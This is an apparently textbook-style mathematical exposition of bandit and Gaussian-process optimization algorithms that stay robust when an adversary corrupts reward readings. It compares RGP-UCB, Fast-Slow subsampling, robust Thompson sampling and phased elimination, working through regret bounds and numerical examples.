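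That protection requires extra queries. When the bounds are valid, the learner queries an input that is 0.1 below the maximum only while twice the multiplier times the standard deviation there is at least 0.1. After $n$ queries there, the standard deviation is about $0.1/\sqrt n$. The learner may query such an input up to 576 times with a multiplier of 12, but only up to 16 times with a multiplier of 2.

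### The algorithm and its regret bound

The robust algorithm is GP-UCB with the larger multiplier. In round $t$ it computes the posterior from the readings it has received, true or false, and queries

$$x_t \in \arg\max_{x\in D}\ \tilde\mu_{t-1}(x)+\Big(\beta_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\Big)\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

It then adds the new reading to the data and repeats. Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) call this algorithm RGP-UCB, for robust GP-UCB.

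The regret proof for GP-UCB carries over with the larger multiplier, so the regret of round $t$ is at most $2(\beta_t+C/\sqrt\lambda)\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. For $\lambda\ge1$, the earlier limit on the sum of the standard deviations gives

$$R_T \le 2\Big(\beta_T+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\Big)\sqrt{4\lambda T\gamma_T} = 4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}+4C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}.$$

The term with $\beta_T$ is the regret bound for GP-UCB without corruption, and corruption adds $4C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the widening but makes the standard deviations fall more slowly. These two effects cancel, so $\lambda$ affects the added term only through $\gamma_T$.

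A small budget $C$ does not change the order of the bound. With $\lambda$, $B$ and $\delta$ fixed, the uncorrupted term grows like $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, so it dominates when $C$ is below about $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. For the Matérn kernel in two dimensions with $\nu=5/2$, the uncorrupted term is of order $T^{11/14}$ and the corruption term is of order $C\,T^{9/14}$. The threshold for $C$ is of order $T^{1/7}$, which is about 4 at $T=10{,}000$.

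The algorithm also controls simple regret. With $\lambda=1$ and the same recommendation rule as for GP-UCB, applied to the widened lower bounds, the simple regret is at most

$$4(\beta_T+C)\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}.$$

Suppose $\beta_T=3$, $\gamma_T=5$, and the recommendation must be within 0.5 of the maximum. The formula gives 2,880 rounds without corruption and 20,480 with $C=5$, because the number of rounds grows with the square of $\beta_T+C$.

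The cumulative bound multiplies the budget $C$ by a quantity that grows with $T$, so the corruption term keeps growing even after the adversary has used up its budget. If an adversary with $C=10$ uses all of it in the first hundred rounds and $\gamma_T$ stays at 5, the term still grows from about 9,000 at $T=10{,}000$ to about 90,000 at $T=1{,}000{,}000$. The learner cannot tell when the budget has run out, so it keeps its confidence bounds fully widened in every round and continues to explore inputs that the true readings would have ruled out. Regret proportional to $C$ is unavoidable, but Bogunovic and colleagues left open whether $C$ has to multiply a term that grows with $T$. Later algorithms that deliberately repeat queries reduce the factor multiplying $C$ for many kernels.

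### Ninety-nine queries of one input

The lemma is loose when the same input is queried repeatedly. With $\lambda=1$, a prior variance of 1 and a budget of 5, the hand calculation shows that the adversary can shift the posterior mean at that input by at most $5/100=0.05$ after 99 queries. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.1, so the lemma allows a shift of $5\times0.1=0.5$, ten times the true maximum.

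The loss occurs in step 2 of the proof. Each of the 99 readings has weight 0.01 in the prediction. An adversary with a limit on $\sum_i|c_i|$ can shift the prediction most by putting its whole budget on the reading with the largest weight, so the worst possible shift is exactly $C\max_i|w_i|$, here $5\times0.01$. The proof replaces the largest weight with the length of the weight vector, which is $\sqrt{99}\times0.01$, or about 0.1.

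For $n$ queries of the same input, the true limit is $C/(n+\lambda)$ and the lemma gives $C/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$. With $n=1$ and $\lambda=1$, these are $0.5C$ and $0.71C$, so the lemma is reasonably accurate when a single observation dominates the prediction. It is too cautious when the weight is spread over many observations.

The learner could calculate $C\max_i|w_i|$ for its own data, since it knows the kernel and the queried inputs. But the weaker bound is a multiple of $\sigma_t(x)$, which the regret proof needs.

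### When the guarantee becomes empty

If $f$ takes values between $-B_0$ and $B_0$, no algorithm can have regret above $2B_0T$. The corruption term alone reaches this level when

$$C=\frac{B_0}{2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\gamma_T}}.$$

The theorem guarantees nothing once the corruption budget reaches a threshold. With $B_0=1$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\gamma_T=5$, the threshold is about 22, an average corruption of about 0.002 per reading. For the linear kernel in a fixed dimension, the budget must stay well below $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. For the Matérn kernel, the limit is of order $T^{\nu/(2\nu+d)}$, which is $T^{5/14}$ in the two-dimensional example.

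An adversary with that budget does not necessarily defeat the algorithm. RGP-UCB was one of the two robust algorithms that withstood the attacks in the 2022 grid experiment, which had a corruption budget of 50 and ran for 50,000 rounds. The 100 grid points are nearly independent, so $\gamma_T$ is about 300, roughly the information gained by querying each point 500 times. The corruption term of the bound is then about 15 per round, but the best and worst of 100 such points usually differ by only about 5, so the theorem cannot explain the algorithm's success. The 99-query calculation suggests that the algorithm succeeds because it queries the same 100 inputs many times over 50,000 rounds, which leaves the adversary able to do much less than the lemma allows.

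Some extra regret is unavoidable, though. An algorithm that tolerates a budget $C$ cannot guarantee regret below about $C/2$, even without corruption, according to the earlier lower bound for two arms with linear rewards. The extra term in RGP-UCB's regret bound is $4C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, much larger than this lower bound.

### Setting the budget too high or too low

The algorithm requires a value for $C$ before it starts. Any upper bound $\bar C\ge C$ keeps the confidence bounds valid, and the regret bound then holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* likewise notes that an overestimate is safe in its setting but can increase the regret bound. If the widening dominates the multiplier, an estimate ten times too high multiplies the corruption term by 10 and the number of queries that the bounds permit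 at an inferior input by about 100. The bounds are widened according to the estimate, so overestimating increases regret even when there is no corruption.

In the 2020 model, each corruption is at most $B_0$ in absolute value, so a learner who is sure that at most $m$ readings are corrupted can set the corruption budget to $C=mB_0$. Without a limit on the size of each corruption, knowing $m$ would not be enough to set $C$.

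If the assumed budget is too low, the bounds are guaranteed only until the total corruption exceeds it, because the lemma uses only the corruption received so far. After that, the true function may lie outside the bounds, and the learner gets no warning. A single reading can exceed the budget, which is why Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, call the assumption of a known, finite budget brittle. In the example of 99 queries, if a broken sensor returned one value that was wrong by 1,000, the mean would move by 10, but a learner that had assumed $C=5$ would have allowed for a shift of only 0.5.

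Moderately underestimating the corruption budget did no harm in the published tests. Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) found the theoretical widening too conservative and used a tenth of it. With $C=50$ and $\lambda=1$, they added 5 to the multiplier instead of 50, as if the budget were 5. RGP-UCB still withstood the attacks, even when the attackers waited until the upper bound of some input had fallen below the best lower bound. Its cumulative regret was generally lower than that of their newer algorithm, which has a stronger guarantee, and they suggest that the analysis of RGP-UCB may be loose. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm* takes a similar shortcut in its tests on linear and logistic rewards, multiplying every algorithm's confidence radius by 1/8 whenever there is corruption. These results cover particular attacks on small finite sets of options, so they don't show that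 a tenth of the widening is safe against an adversary who knows the learner uses it.

A learner with no credible value for $C$ needs a different method, such as the random subsampling described in the next section.

### Thompson sampling with a corruption bonus

Thompson sampling explores through random sampling instead of upper bounds. In each round, the learner draws a random value for every option from its posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. Uncertain options sometimes get high draws, so the learner keeps trying them. False readings cause the same problem here as in GP-UCB, because an option whose posterior mean is too low rarely gets the highest draw.

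Xu, Wang and Singh (2026), in *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits*, adapt the method to a known budget. "Gaussian" here refers to the prior distributions, not to Gaussian processes with a general kernel. Their results cover $N$ independent arms and linear contextual bandits, in which each option has a vector of $d$ features in every round and the expected reward is linear in those features. Their adversary sees the learner's chosen arm and the true reward before choosing the corruption, so the randomness of Thompson sampling doesn't protect the learner.

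For independent arms, the preprint *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) gives the rule. After $k$ pulls of an arm, the learner draws that arm's value from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \frac{r_1+\dots+r_k}{k+1}+\frac{C}{k+1}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the rewards it received. Apart from the bonus $C/(k+1)$, this is the posterior from the hand calculation with $\lambda=1$. The bonus is exactly the largest shift that the adversary can cause. After 99 pulls with $C=5$ it is 0.05, while RGP-UCB would add 0.5 to the upper bound.

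The smaller bonus leads to a better bound. The adversary can no longer push the best arm's mean below what uncorrupted rewards would have given. It can still make an inferior arm look better, but the false rewards and the bonus together raise that arm's mean by at most $2C/(k+1)$. If the arm is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, this excess becomes small relative to $\Delta$ after a number of pulls proportional to $C/\Delta$. Each such pull costs $\Delta$, so corruption adds regret of order $C$ per arm, whatever the value of $\Delta$. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is of order

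$$\sqrt{NT\ln N}+NC+N.$$

Here $C$ is not multiplied by any function of $T$. The theorem is useful only for its order of growth, because the constant in the proof contains $e^{64}$, about $6\times10^{27}$. In simulations with five arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 25, the robust method found the best arm early, while the regret of standard UCB and Thompson sampling kept rising quickly. When the learner knew $C$, regret grew roughly in proportion to it.

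For linear rewards, one false reading affects the estimates for many options, and there is no count of pulls to divide by. Xu and colleagues use a weighting scheme that comes from He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Each observation gets the weight

$$w_t=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)}\Big\}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\sqrt d}{C},$$

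where $\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ is the uncertainty about the chosen option before the observation. In Gaussian-process terms, a weight of $w_t$ is the same as assuming a noise variance of $1/w_t$ for that reading. With $d=5$ and $C=200$, the values used in one of the simulations, $\alpha$ is about 0.011. A reading at an option whose standard deviation is 1 then counts as if its noise variance were about 90.

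By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a corruption $c_s$ moves the estimate at $x$ by at most $w_s\,\sigma_{s-1}(x_s)\,|c_s|\,\sigma_t(x)$, and the weighting keeps $w_s\,\sigma_{s-1}(x_s)$ at or below $\alpha$. The total shift is therefore at most $\alpha C\sigma_t(x)=\sqrt d\,\sigma_t(x)$, so the learner's allowance for corruption no longer grows with $C$. But the weighting also means that the learner gains little information from its most uncertain choices, and a larger $C$ slows learning further.

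The resulting weighted bound on regret is of order $d^{3/2}(\sqrt T+C)$, up to logarithmic factors. For the linear kernel, the corruption term in the RGP-UCB bound is of order $C\sqrt{dT}$. With $d=5$ and $T=5{,}000$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, $C$ is multiplied by 11 in the weighted bound and by 158 in the RGP-UCB bound. The weighted bound does not carry over directly to the SE and Matérn kernels, which correspond to infinitely many features.

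Xu and colleagues compared their linear Thompson sampling method with the algorithm of He and colleagues, which uses the same weights but picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. Thompson sampling did slightly worse when both methods were given $C$ and much better when neither was, especially under heavy corruption.

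## Handling an unknown corruption budget by random subsampling

RGP-UCB needs a value for $C$ before it starts, and its regret bound grows with that value even if no observations are corrupted. Random subsampling removes both drawbacks if the adversary must choose its corruption before the learner makes a random draw. The learner assigns a random share of the rounds to a cautious copy of the algorithm. Because the adversary cannot predict which rounds these will be, most of its corruption falls on the others.

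The idea comes from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), the paper that began research on corrupted bandits. Their motivating example was click fraud, in which a bot makes an advertisement look unprofitable by repeatedly triggering it without clicking, although most of the traffic is honest. They studied an elimination algorithm for $K$ independent arms, which can permanently discard the best arm after a few early false readings. Widening each arm's confidence interval by $C/n$ after $n$ pulls prevents this, but adds regret proportional to $C$ even when the data are honest. Lykouris and colleagues therefore ran a fast copy and a slow copy of the algorithm side by side. Bogunovic and colleagues extended this scheme to Gaussian processes in 2020 as Fast-Slow GP-UCB.

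### How little corruption the slow learner receives

Fast-Slow GP-UCB still takes the corruption budget $C$ as a parameter. It keeps two GP models, a slow learner and a fast learner, with separate data. In each round it runs the slow learner with probability $1/C$ (or always, if $C\le1$) and the fast learner otherwise. Only the learner that runs chooses an input and records the observation.

The adversary knows these probabilities but chooses its corruptions $c_t(x)$ before the draw. A corruption reaches the slow learner with probability $1/C$, and the corruptions sum to at most $C$, so the slow learner receives at most 1 unit on average. The actual amount can be higher by chance. If no single corruption exceeds $B_0$, a concentration inequality limits the excess to $2+B_0\ln(1/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the slow learner's total is therefore at most

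$$3+B_0\ln(1/\delta).$$

For $C=50$, $B_0=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 6 units. It would still be about 6 for $C=5{,}000$, but the slow learner would then run in only one round out of 5,000. The cap $B_0$ matters because a single very large corruption reaches the slow learner either in full or not at all. With $C=50$ and $B_0=50$, the formula gives 153, which is more than the whole budget.

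The slow learner widens its bounds as RGP-UCB does, with this small total in place of $C$. The proof splits the failure probability five ways, so the slow learner adds $3+B_0\ln(5/\delta)$ to the multiplier, or 7.6 in the example, where RGP-UCB would add 50. However, the slow learner has only a fiftieth of the data. If the ordinary multiplier is 3 and all $n$ rounds go to one input, the bounds there extend about $53/\sqrt n$ either side of the mean for RGP-UCB and $75/\sqrt n$ for the slow learner. The RGP-UCB width grows like $C$ and the slow learner's like $\sqrt C$, so in this example subsampling gives narrower bounds only when $C$ exceeds about 106.

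### The fast learner and the consistency test

The fast learner uses the ordinary multiplier, so corruption can invalidate its bounds. To limit the damage, it chooses

$$x_t\in\arg\max_{x\in D}\ \min\big\{\overline{\text{ucb}}_F(x),\ \overline{\text{ucb}}_S(x)\big\},$$

where $F$ and $S$ stand for fast and slow, and the bar means the smallest upper bound that the learner has computed at $x$ so far. The algorithm likewise keeps the largest lower bound so far.

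After each round, the algorithm tests whether the fast upper bound lies below the slow lower bound at any input. Without corruption, both sets of bounds contain $f$ with high probability, so this cannot happen. If it does, somebody has falsified readings, and the algorithm switches permanently to RGP-UCB with the full budget $C$, using all the data from both learners. In the earlier example of a peak lost after three false readings, the upper bound at $x^*$ fell to 0.83. The test would detect this attack once the slow lower bound at $x^*$ rose above 0.83.

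The test checks only whether the fast learner is too pessimistic. Corrupted observations that make the fast learner too optimistic matter less, because the slow learner's upper bound caps the score of every input.

The same test keeps the fast learner from choosing inputs that the slow learner has ruled out. Suppose the slow upper bound at $x$ is below the slow lower bound at another input $x'$. Then the score of $x$ is also below this lower bound. Both upper bounds at $x'$ are at least as high as this lower bound, the slow one because the slow bounds are valid and the fast one because the test has not detected a conflict. So $x'$ has a higher score than $x$, and the fast learner does not choose $x$.

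The slow learner must also rule out bad inputs within a reasonable time. Under the plain UCB rule, a bad input's upper bound could settle just below $f(x^*)$, too low for the learner to query the input again and too high to rule it out. The slow learner therefore doubles the multiplier when choosing queries and uses the normal one when ruling inputs out. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that it rules out an input that is $\Delta$ below the maximum after about $6{,}400\,\beta_S^2\gamma/\Delta^2$ of its own queries, where $\beta_S$ is its multiplier. With $\beta_S=10.6$, $\gamma=5$ and $\Delta=0.5$, that is 14 million slow queries, or 720 million rounds at $C=50$. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding growth rates but not for estimating practical running times.

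### Layers for an unknown budget

If $C$ is unknown, the learner cannot set the probability to $1/C$. The layered version runs $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ learners, one per layer, and picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, giving the small remaining probability to layer 1. By the same argument as before, every layer with $2^\ell\ge C$ receives only a small amount of corruption, and the learner doesn't need to know which layer is the first to meet this condition. For $T=10{,}000$ there are 14 layers. If $C=50$, layer 6 is the first robust one, and it runs about 156 times.

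Each layer keeps a set of inputs that could still be the maximizer, and when one layer eliminates an input, all faster layers eliminate it too. A fast layer may wrongly discard $x^*$ and keep querying a worse input, but only until a robust layer eliminates that input. If a layer's set becomes empty, the next slower layer with a nonempty set chooses the query. This version needs neither the consistency test nor the switch to RGP-UCB.

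The table compares the regret bounds with $B$, $B_0$ and $\delta$ fixed, leaving out logarithmic factors outside $\gamma_T$.

| Algorithm | Needs $C$ | Regret without corruption | Regret with corruption, as stated | Regret with corruption, from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGP-UCB | Yes | $\gamma_T\sqrt T+C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | $\gamma_T\sqrt T+C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | same |
| Fast-Slow GP-UCB | Yes | $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ | $(1+C)\,\gamma_T\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt C\,\gamma_T\sqrt T+C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ |
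| Layered version | No | $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ | $(1+C)\,\gamma_T\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt C\,\gamma_T\sqrt T+C$ |

Both randomized algorithms match GP-UCB on uncorrupted data, up to a constant for Fast-Slow GP-UCB and a factor of order $\log T$ for the layered version. Under corruption, the stated theorems multiply the whole GP-UCB bound by $(1+C)\ln(T/\delta)$. The resulting corruption term is larger than RGP-UCB's by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ and a logarithmic factor. For the Matérn kernel in two dimensions with $\nu=5/2$, it grows like $C\,T^{11/14}$, compared with $C\,T^{9/14}$ for RGP-UCB.

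The appendix of the 2020 paper derives a smaller regret penalty for not knowing $C$. With high probability, at most $N=C\ln(5T/\delta)$ fast rounds separate two slow rounds, which is about 690 for $C=50$ and $T=10{,}000$. The regret per fast round shrinks like one over the square root of the number of slow queries so far, so the total over all rounds is proportional to $\sqrt{NT}$, and hence to $\sqrt C$. Bogunovic and colleagues rounded $\sqrt C$ up to $C$ for simplicity, since the switch to RGP-UCB already contributes a term proportional to $C$. The layered version has no such switch, so the rounding makes its bound looser than necessary. Under the unrounded bound, not knowing $C$ does not increase the bound's order of growth once $C$ exceeds $\gamma_T$, apart from logarithms. But the RGP-UCB bound also holds against adversaries who act after the draw, so the two guarantees are not interchangeable.

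### From multiplying by the budget to adding it

For independent arms, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, soon replaced the multiplication with an addition. If arm $i$ is worse than the best arm by $\Delta_i$, the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues has regret of order $KC\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$, up to logarithms. The newer algorithm, BARBAR, achieves

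$$KC+\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

up to logarithms in the second term, also without knowing $C$. When the gaps are as small as $\sqrt{K/T}$, the hardest case, its regret keeps the uncorrupted rate up to $C$ of order $\sqrt{T/K}$. At that level the older bound is already larger than $T$. Additive bounds have since become the standard benchmark for such algorithms, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026).

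BARBAR never eliminates an arm. It works in epochs of rapidly growing length and estimates each arm's gap using only data from the previous epoch. An arm with estimated gap $\hat\Delta$ gets a number of pulls proportional to $1/\hat\Delta^2$, at random times within the epoch. If corrupted readings make the best arm look worse by 0.5, that arm still gets a few pulls in the next epoch, and uncorrupted readings there can correct its estimated gap.

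The random timing again dilutes the corruption. Suppose an epoch has $N$ rounds, an arm gets $n$ of them, and the adversary corrupts that arm's readings by a total of $C_m$. On average, only $C_m n/N$ of this corruption reaches the learner. Averaged over the $n$ pulls, it shifts the arm's average reward by about $C_m/N$, however rarely the learner pulls the arm. The effect of early corruption therefore fades as the epochs lengthen.

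Gupta and colleagues left correlated arms as an open problem. In parallel, Li and colleagues used a similar approach for linear rewards, relying on the gaps between corner points of the domain. Bogunovic and colleagues saw no way to extend this use of gaps to general kernels, so they built on the older layered scheme despite its weaker bounds.

### If the adversary acts after the draw

All of these results assume that the adversary chooses its corruption before the random draw. An adversary that sees the chosen input first can often infer which learner is running, because two learners with different data rarely choose the same point in a continuous domain. It can then save its whole budget for the slow learner.

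Suppose two unrelated inputs have true values 1 and 0.9, with a budget of $C=200$ and $B_0=1$. The adversary lowers the slow learner's first 200 readings of the better input from 1 to 0. With $\lambda=1$ and a multiplier of 10.6, the slow learner's upper bound for that input falls to $10.6/\sqrt{201}$, about 0.75. The algorithm keeps the smallest upper bound it has computed, so later uncorrupted readings cannot raise the fast learner's score for this input. The other input scores at least 0.9, so the fast learner chooses it and loses 0.1 in every round, even though all of the fast learner's readings are uncorrupted. The consistency test doesn't help, because the slow learner underestimates the better input and is accurate at the other.

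An adversary who had to commit before the draw would also have to corrupt the rounds in which the fast learner ran, so corrupting 200 slow readings would take a total corruption of about $200\times200=40{,}000$. The layered version has the same weakness, since an elimination in a rarely used layer applies to all faster layers.

### What no algorithm can do without knowing the budget

A better algorithm could not fully remove this weakness. The limit mentioned earlier for linear rewards applies here: if the learner does not know $C$ and the adversary sees its choices, corruption of order $R/d$ can force linear regret, where $R$ is the learner's guarantee on uncorrupted problems. He and colleagues proved this by extending the two-dimensional argument of Bogunovic and colleagues, and a short version of the proof appears in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized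 Linear Bandits*:

1. In the uncorrupted problem, option 1 pays $\Delta$ on average and the other $d-1$ options pay 0. Each pull of another option costs $\Delta$, so some option $j$ gets at most $R/(\Delta(d-1))$ pulls on average.
2. In a second problem, option $j$ pays $2\Delta$ and everything else is the same. The adversary subtracts $2\Delta$ from the first $m=2R/(\Delta(d-1))$ readings of option $j$.
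3. The learner's data look exactly like data from the first problem until it has pulled option $j$ more than $m$ times. By Markov's inequality, it stays within $m$ pulls with probability at least 1/2. It then loses at least $\Delta$ in each of the other $T-m$ rounds.

With $d=11$, $\Delta=0.1$, $R=5{,}000$ and a million rounds, the adversary corrupts at most 10,000 readings, for a total corruption of 2,000, and the expected regret is at least 49,500. The adversary needs to corrupt a reading only when the learner tries option $j$. If the learner made those trials in random rounds and the adversary had to choose its corruption before seeing the learner's choice, the adversary would need a corruption of 0.2 in every round, or 200,000 in total.

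This problem is Gaussian-process optimization with a linear kernel, so any GP algorithm that covers linear functions faces the same limit. A learner can still guess a budget $\bar C$. The weighted algorithm of He and colleagues has regret of order $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$, up to logarithms, if $C\le\bar C$, and no useful guarantee otherwise. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt T$ preserves the uncorrupted rate up to $C=\sqrt T$, which is as far as the limit allows, up to logarithms. For $K$ independent arms and an adversary who again sees the learner's choice, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives a corruption term of order $KC$ when the learner knows the budget and $KC^2$ when it does not.

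Linear bandits show no such penalty against an adversary who commits first. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces COBE, which runs an algorithm for known budgets under several guesses of $C$ and selects among them. Applied to the weighted algorithm, COBE gives regret of order $d\sqrt T+dC$ without knowledge of $C$, where $C$ is the sum over rounds of the largest corruption to any option. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) obtains a similar additive bound for general classes of nonlinear functions, with $C$ multiplied by a measure of the class's complexity. COBE can't simply take RGP-UCB as its base, because a regret bound linear in $C$ does not by itself satisfy COBE's conditions on the base algorithm.

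Adaptation also worsens performance on uncorrupted data, which the rates do not show. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tests a method that compares several possible corruption levels on one shared set of data. Over 80,000 rounds with a corruption level of 4,000, corruption worsened the method's performance by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a non-robust method. But the comparisons used up enough rounds that the paper does not claim the adaptive method is better overall.

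## Repeating queries to dilute corruption, and the limits that remain

RGP-UCB allows for the worst placement of false readings, even when the learner has queried one input so often that no single reading matters much. In the earlier example of 99 queries, it allows for ten times the shift that the adversary can cause. In 2022, Bogunovic and colleagues introduced Robust GP Phased Elimination (RGP-PE), which dilutes the corruption by querying a few inputs many times each. Its regret bound no longer multiplies the corruption budget $C$ by $\sqrt T$. The learner must still know $C$, and the adversary sees every chosen input before corrupting the reading.

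### Planning an epoch before querying

RGP-PE works in epochs and keeps a set of active inputs, those that could still be the maximizer. At first this is the whole domain. Epoch $h$ has a planned length of $l_h=2^{h+1}$, so the plans cover 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each epoch has five steps:

1. The algorithm picks $l_h$ inputs on paper, without evaluating any of them. Each pick is the active input with the largest posterior standard deviation. No readings are necessary, because the standard deviation depends only on the inputs.
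2. It recomputes the standard deviations only now and then. Between updates the same input remains the most uncertain, so the plan repeats it.
3. It carries out the plan. An input that fills a share $\xi(x)$ of the plan gets $\lceil l_h\max\{\xi(x),\psi\}\rceil$ queries, so every chosen input gets at least a share $\psi$ of the planned length.
4. It averages the readings at each input and computes a posterior from this epoch's data alone.
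5. It discards every active input whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower bound.

A determinant test controls the updates in step 2. If the last update came after $t'$ picks, the next one comes at the first $t$ for which

$$\det(I+\lambda^{-1}K_t)>\eta\,\det(I+\lambda^{-1}K_{t'}),$$

where $\eta>1$ is a constant. Half the logarithm of this determinant is the information that the picks would provide, so each update means that the plan has gained at least $\tfrac12\ln\eta$ since the previous one.

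For unrelated inputs with prior variance 1 and $\lambda=1$, the determinant is the product of $1+n$ over all inputs, where $n$ counts the picks of each. With $\eta=e$, a new input gets two picks in a row, because $1+n$ first exceeds $e$ at $n=2$. The plan's first return to that input adds six more picks, and its second adds sixteen.

The total information cannot exceed $\gamma_T$, so a plan contains at most about $2\gamma_T/\ln\eta$ distinct inputs, however long it is. With $\gamma_T=5$ and $\eta=e$, the limit is about ten. In the theory, $\psi=\ln\eta/(2\gamma_T)$, which is 0.1 here, so each chosen input in a 1,024-round plan gets at least 103 queries. This minimum lengthens the epoch to at most $3l_h$.

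Using outdated standard deviations costs little. Until the test triggers an update, the old variance at any input is at most $\eta$ times the current one. Every pick was also at least as uncertain as any active input is at the end of the epoch. The limit on summed standard deviations from the GP-UCB proof therefore gives, for all active inputs,

$$\sigma(x)\le\sqrt{\eta(2\lambda+1)\gamma_T/l_h}.$$

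Planning ahead also avoids the $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the GP-UCB multiplier. The queries of an RGP-PE epoch do not depend on that epoch's readings, so on a finite domain with $|D|$ inputs a multiplier of

$$\beta=B+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln(|D|/\delta)}$$

is enough, with $\delta$ shared out among the epochs. For 100 inputs, $B=1$, $\sigma=0.5$, $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_T=300$, the GP-UCB multiplier is about 13 and this one stays below 4 for the first dozen epochs. On a continuous domain, a fine grid gives the same rates up to logarithmic factors. In exchange, the algorithm ignores the readings of all earlier epochs.

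### Why averaging alone changes nothing

The averaging in step 4 has no effect on its own, although Bogunovic and colleagues present it as a new, more robust estimator. Two queries of the same input have identical rows in the kernel matrix and identical entries in $k_t(x)$, so swapping them doesn't change the formula for the posterior mean, and both readings get the same weight. If $n$ readings at one input each have weight $w$, they contribute $w(y_1+\dots+y_n)$ to the prediction. If each reading is replaced by their average, they contribute $nw$ times the average, which is the same number. The proof in the 2022 paper uses this identity for the noise, and it also holds for the corruptions.

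An adversary therefore gains or loses nothing when the learner averages. The improvement over RGP-UCB comes from the sampling plan, together with an analysis that takes the repeats into account. If an epoch has $u$ queries and every queried input gets at least $u_{\min}$ of them, the new lemma limits the shift in the posterior mean to

$$|\tilde\mu(x)-\mu(x)|\le\frac{C\sqrt u}{\lambda\,u_{\min}}\,\sigma(x).$$

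The old lemma had $C/\sqrt\lambda$ in place of the fraction. In the 99-query example, the new limit is almost exactly the shift the adversary can achieve. For ten unrelated inputs queried 100 times each, with $\lambda=1$, the factor multiplying $C\sigma(x)$ falls from 1 to 0.32.

The new lemma is still generous to the adversary when there are several inputs, because its proof allows the adversary to spend the full budget $C$ on each of them at once. Counting the budget only once takes two lines. The proof for RGP-UCB showed that the squared weights of all readings add up to at most $\sigma^2(x)/\lambda$. The $n$ readings at one input share a common weight $w$, so $nw^2\le\sigma^2(x)/\lambda$, and no reading has a weight above $\sigma(x)/\sqrt{\lambda u_{\min}}$. A total corruption of $C$ then shifts the mean by at most

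$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{\lambda\,u_{\min}}}\,\sigma(x).$$

With ten inputs, the factor is now 0.1. The published theorem uses the looser version.

### Adding up the epochs

An input active in one epoch survived the elimination at the end of the previous epoch, so its upper bound was at least as high as the true maximizer's lower bound. Its regret is therefore at most four times the widened multiplier times the largest standard deviation in that previous epoch.

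Let $l$ be the planned length of the previous epoch, and ignore constants. Every queried input had at least $l/\gamma_T$ queries, so the widening is of order $C\sqrt l/(l/\gamma_T)=C\gamma_T/\sqrt l$. The standard deviations are of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T/l}$. Multiplying gives a regret per query of order

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_T}{l}}+\frac{C\gamma_T^{3/2}}{l}.$$

The current epoch has order $l$ queries, so it adds $\beta\sqrt{l\gamma_T}+C\gamma_T^{3/2}$. The corruption part is the same for every epoch, because an epoch of twice the length has twice as many queries but half the corruption allowance per query. There are at most $\log_2T$ epochs, and up to logarithmic factors

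$$R_T\lesssim\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+C\gamma_T^{3/2}.$$

This was the first bound for corrupted Gaussian-process optimization in which the corruption budget does not multiply the regret without corruption. With the tighter count of the budget, the widening is $C\sqrt{\gamma_T/l}$, and the same steps give a corruption term of $C\gamma_T$.

The dependence on $C$ is only loosely additive, because a power of $\gamma_T$ still multiplies $C$. Up to logarithms, the corruption term is $Cd^{3/2}$ for the linear kernel. For the SE kernel it is $C$ times a power of $\log T$. For the Matérn kernel it is $C\,T^{3d/(4\nu+2d)}$, which grows more slowly than RGP-UCB's corruption term when $\nu>d/2$. RGP-UCB's term has the smaller exponent on rougher functions, but the uncorrupted part of its bound already exceeds $T$ in that case.

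Without constant and logarithmic factors, the newer corruption term, $\gamma_T^{3/2}$, is smaller than RGP-UCB's $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ once $T$ exceeds $\gamma_T^2$. But with $\eta=e$ and $\lambda=1$, the factor in the newer term's published proof is about $237\log_2T$, compared with 4 for RGP-UCB. If $\gamma_T$ stayed at 5, the newer term would become smaller only after about 60 million rounds.

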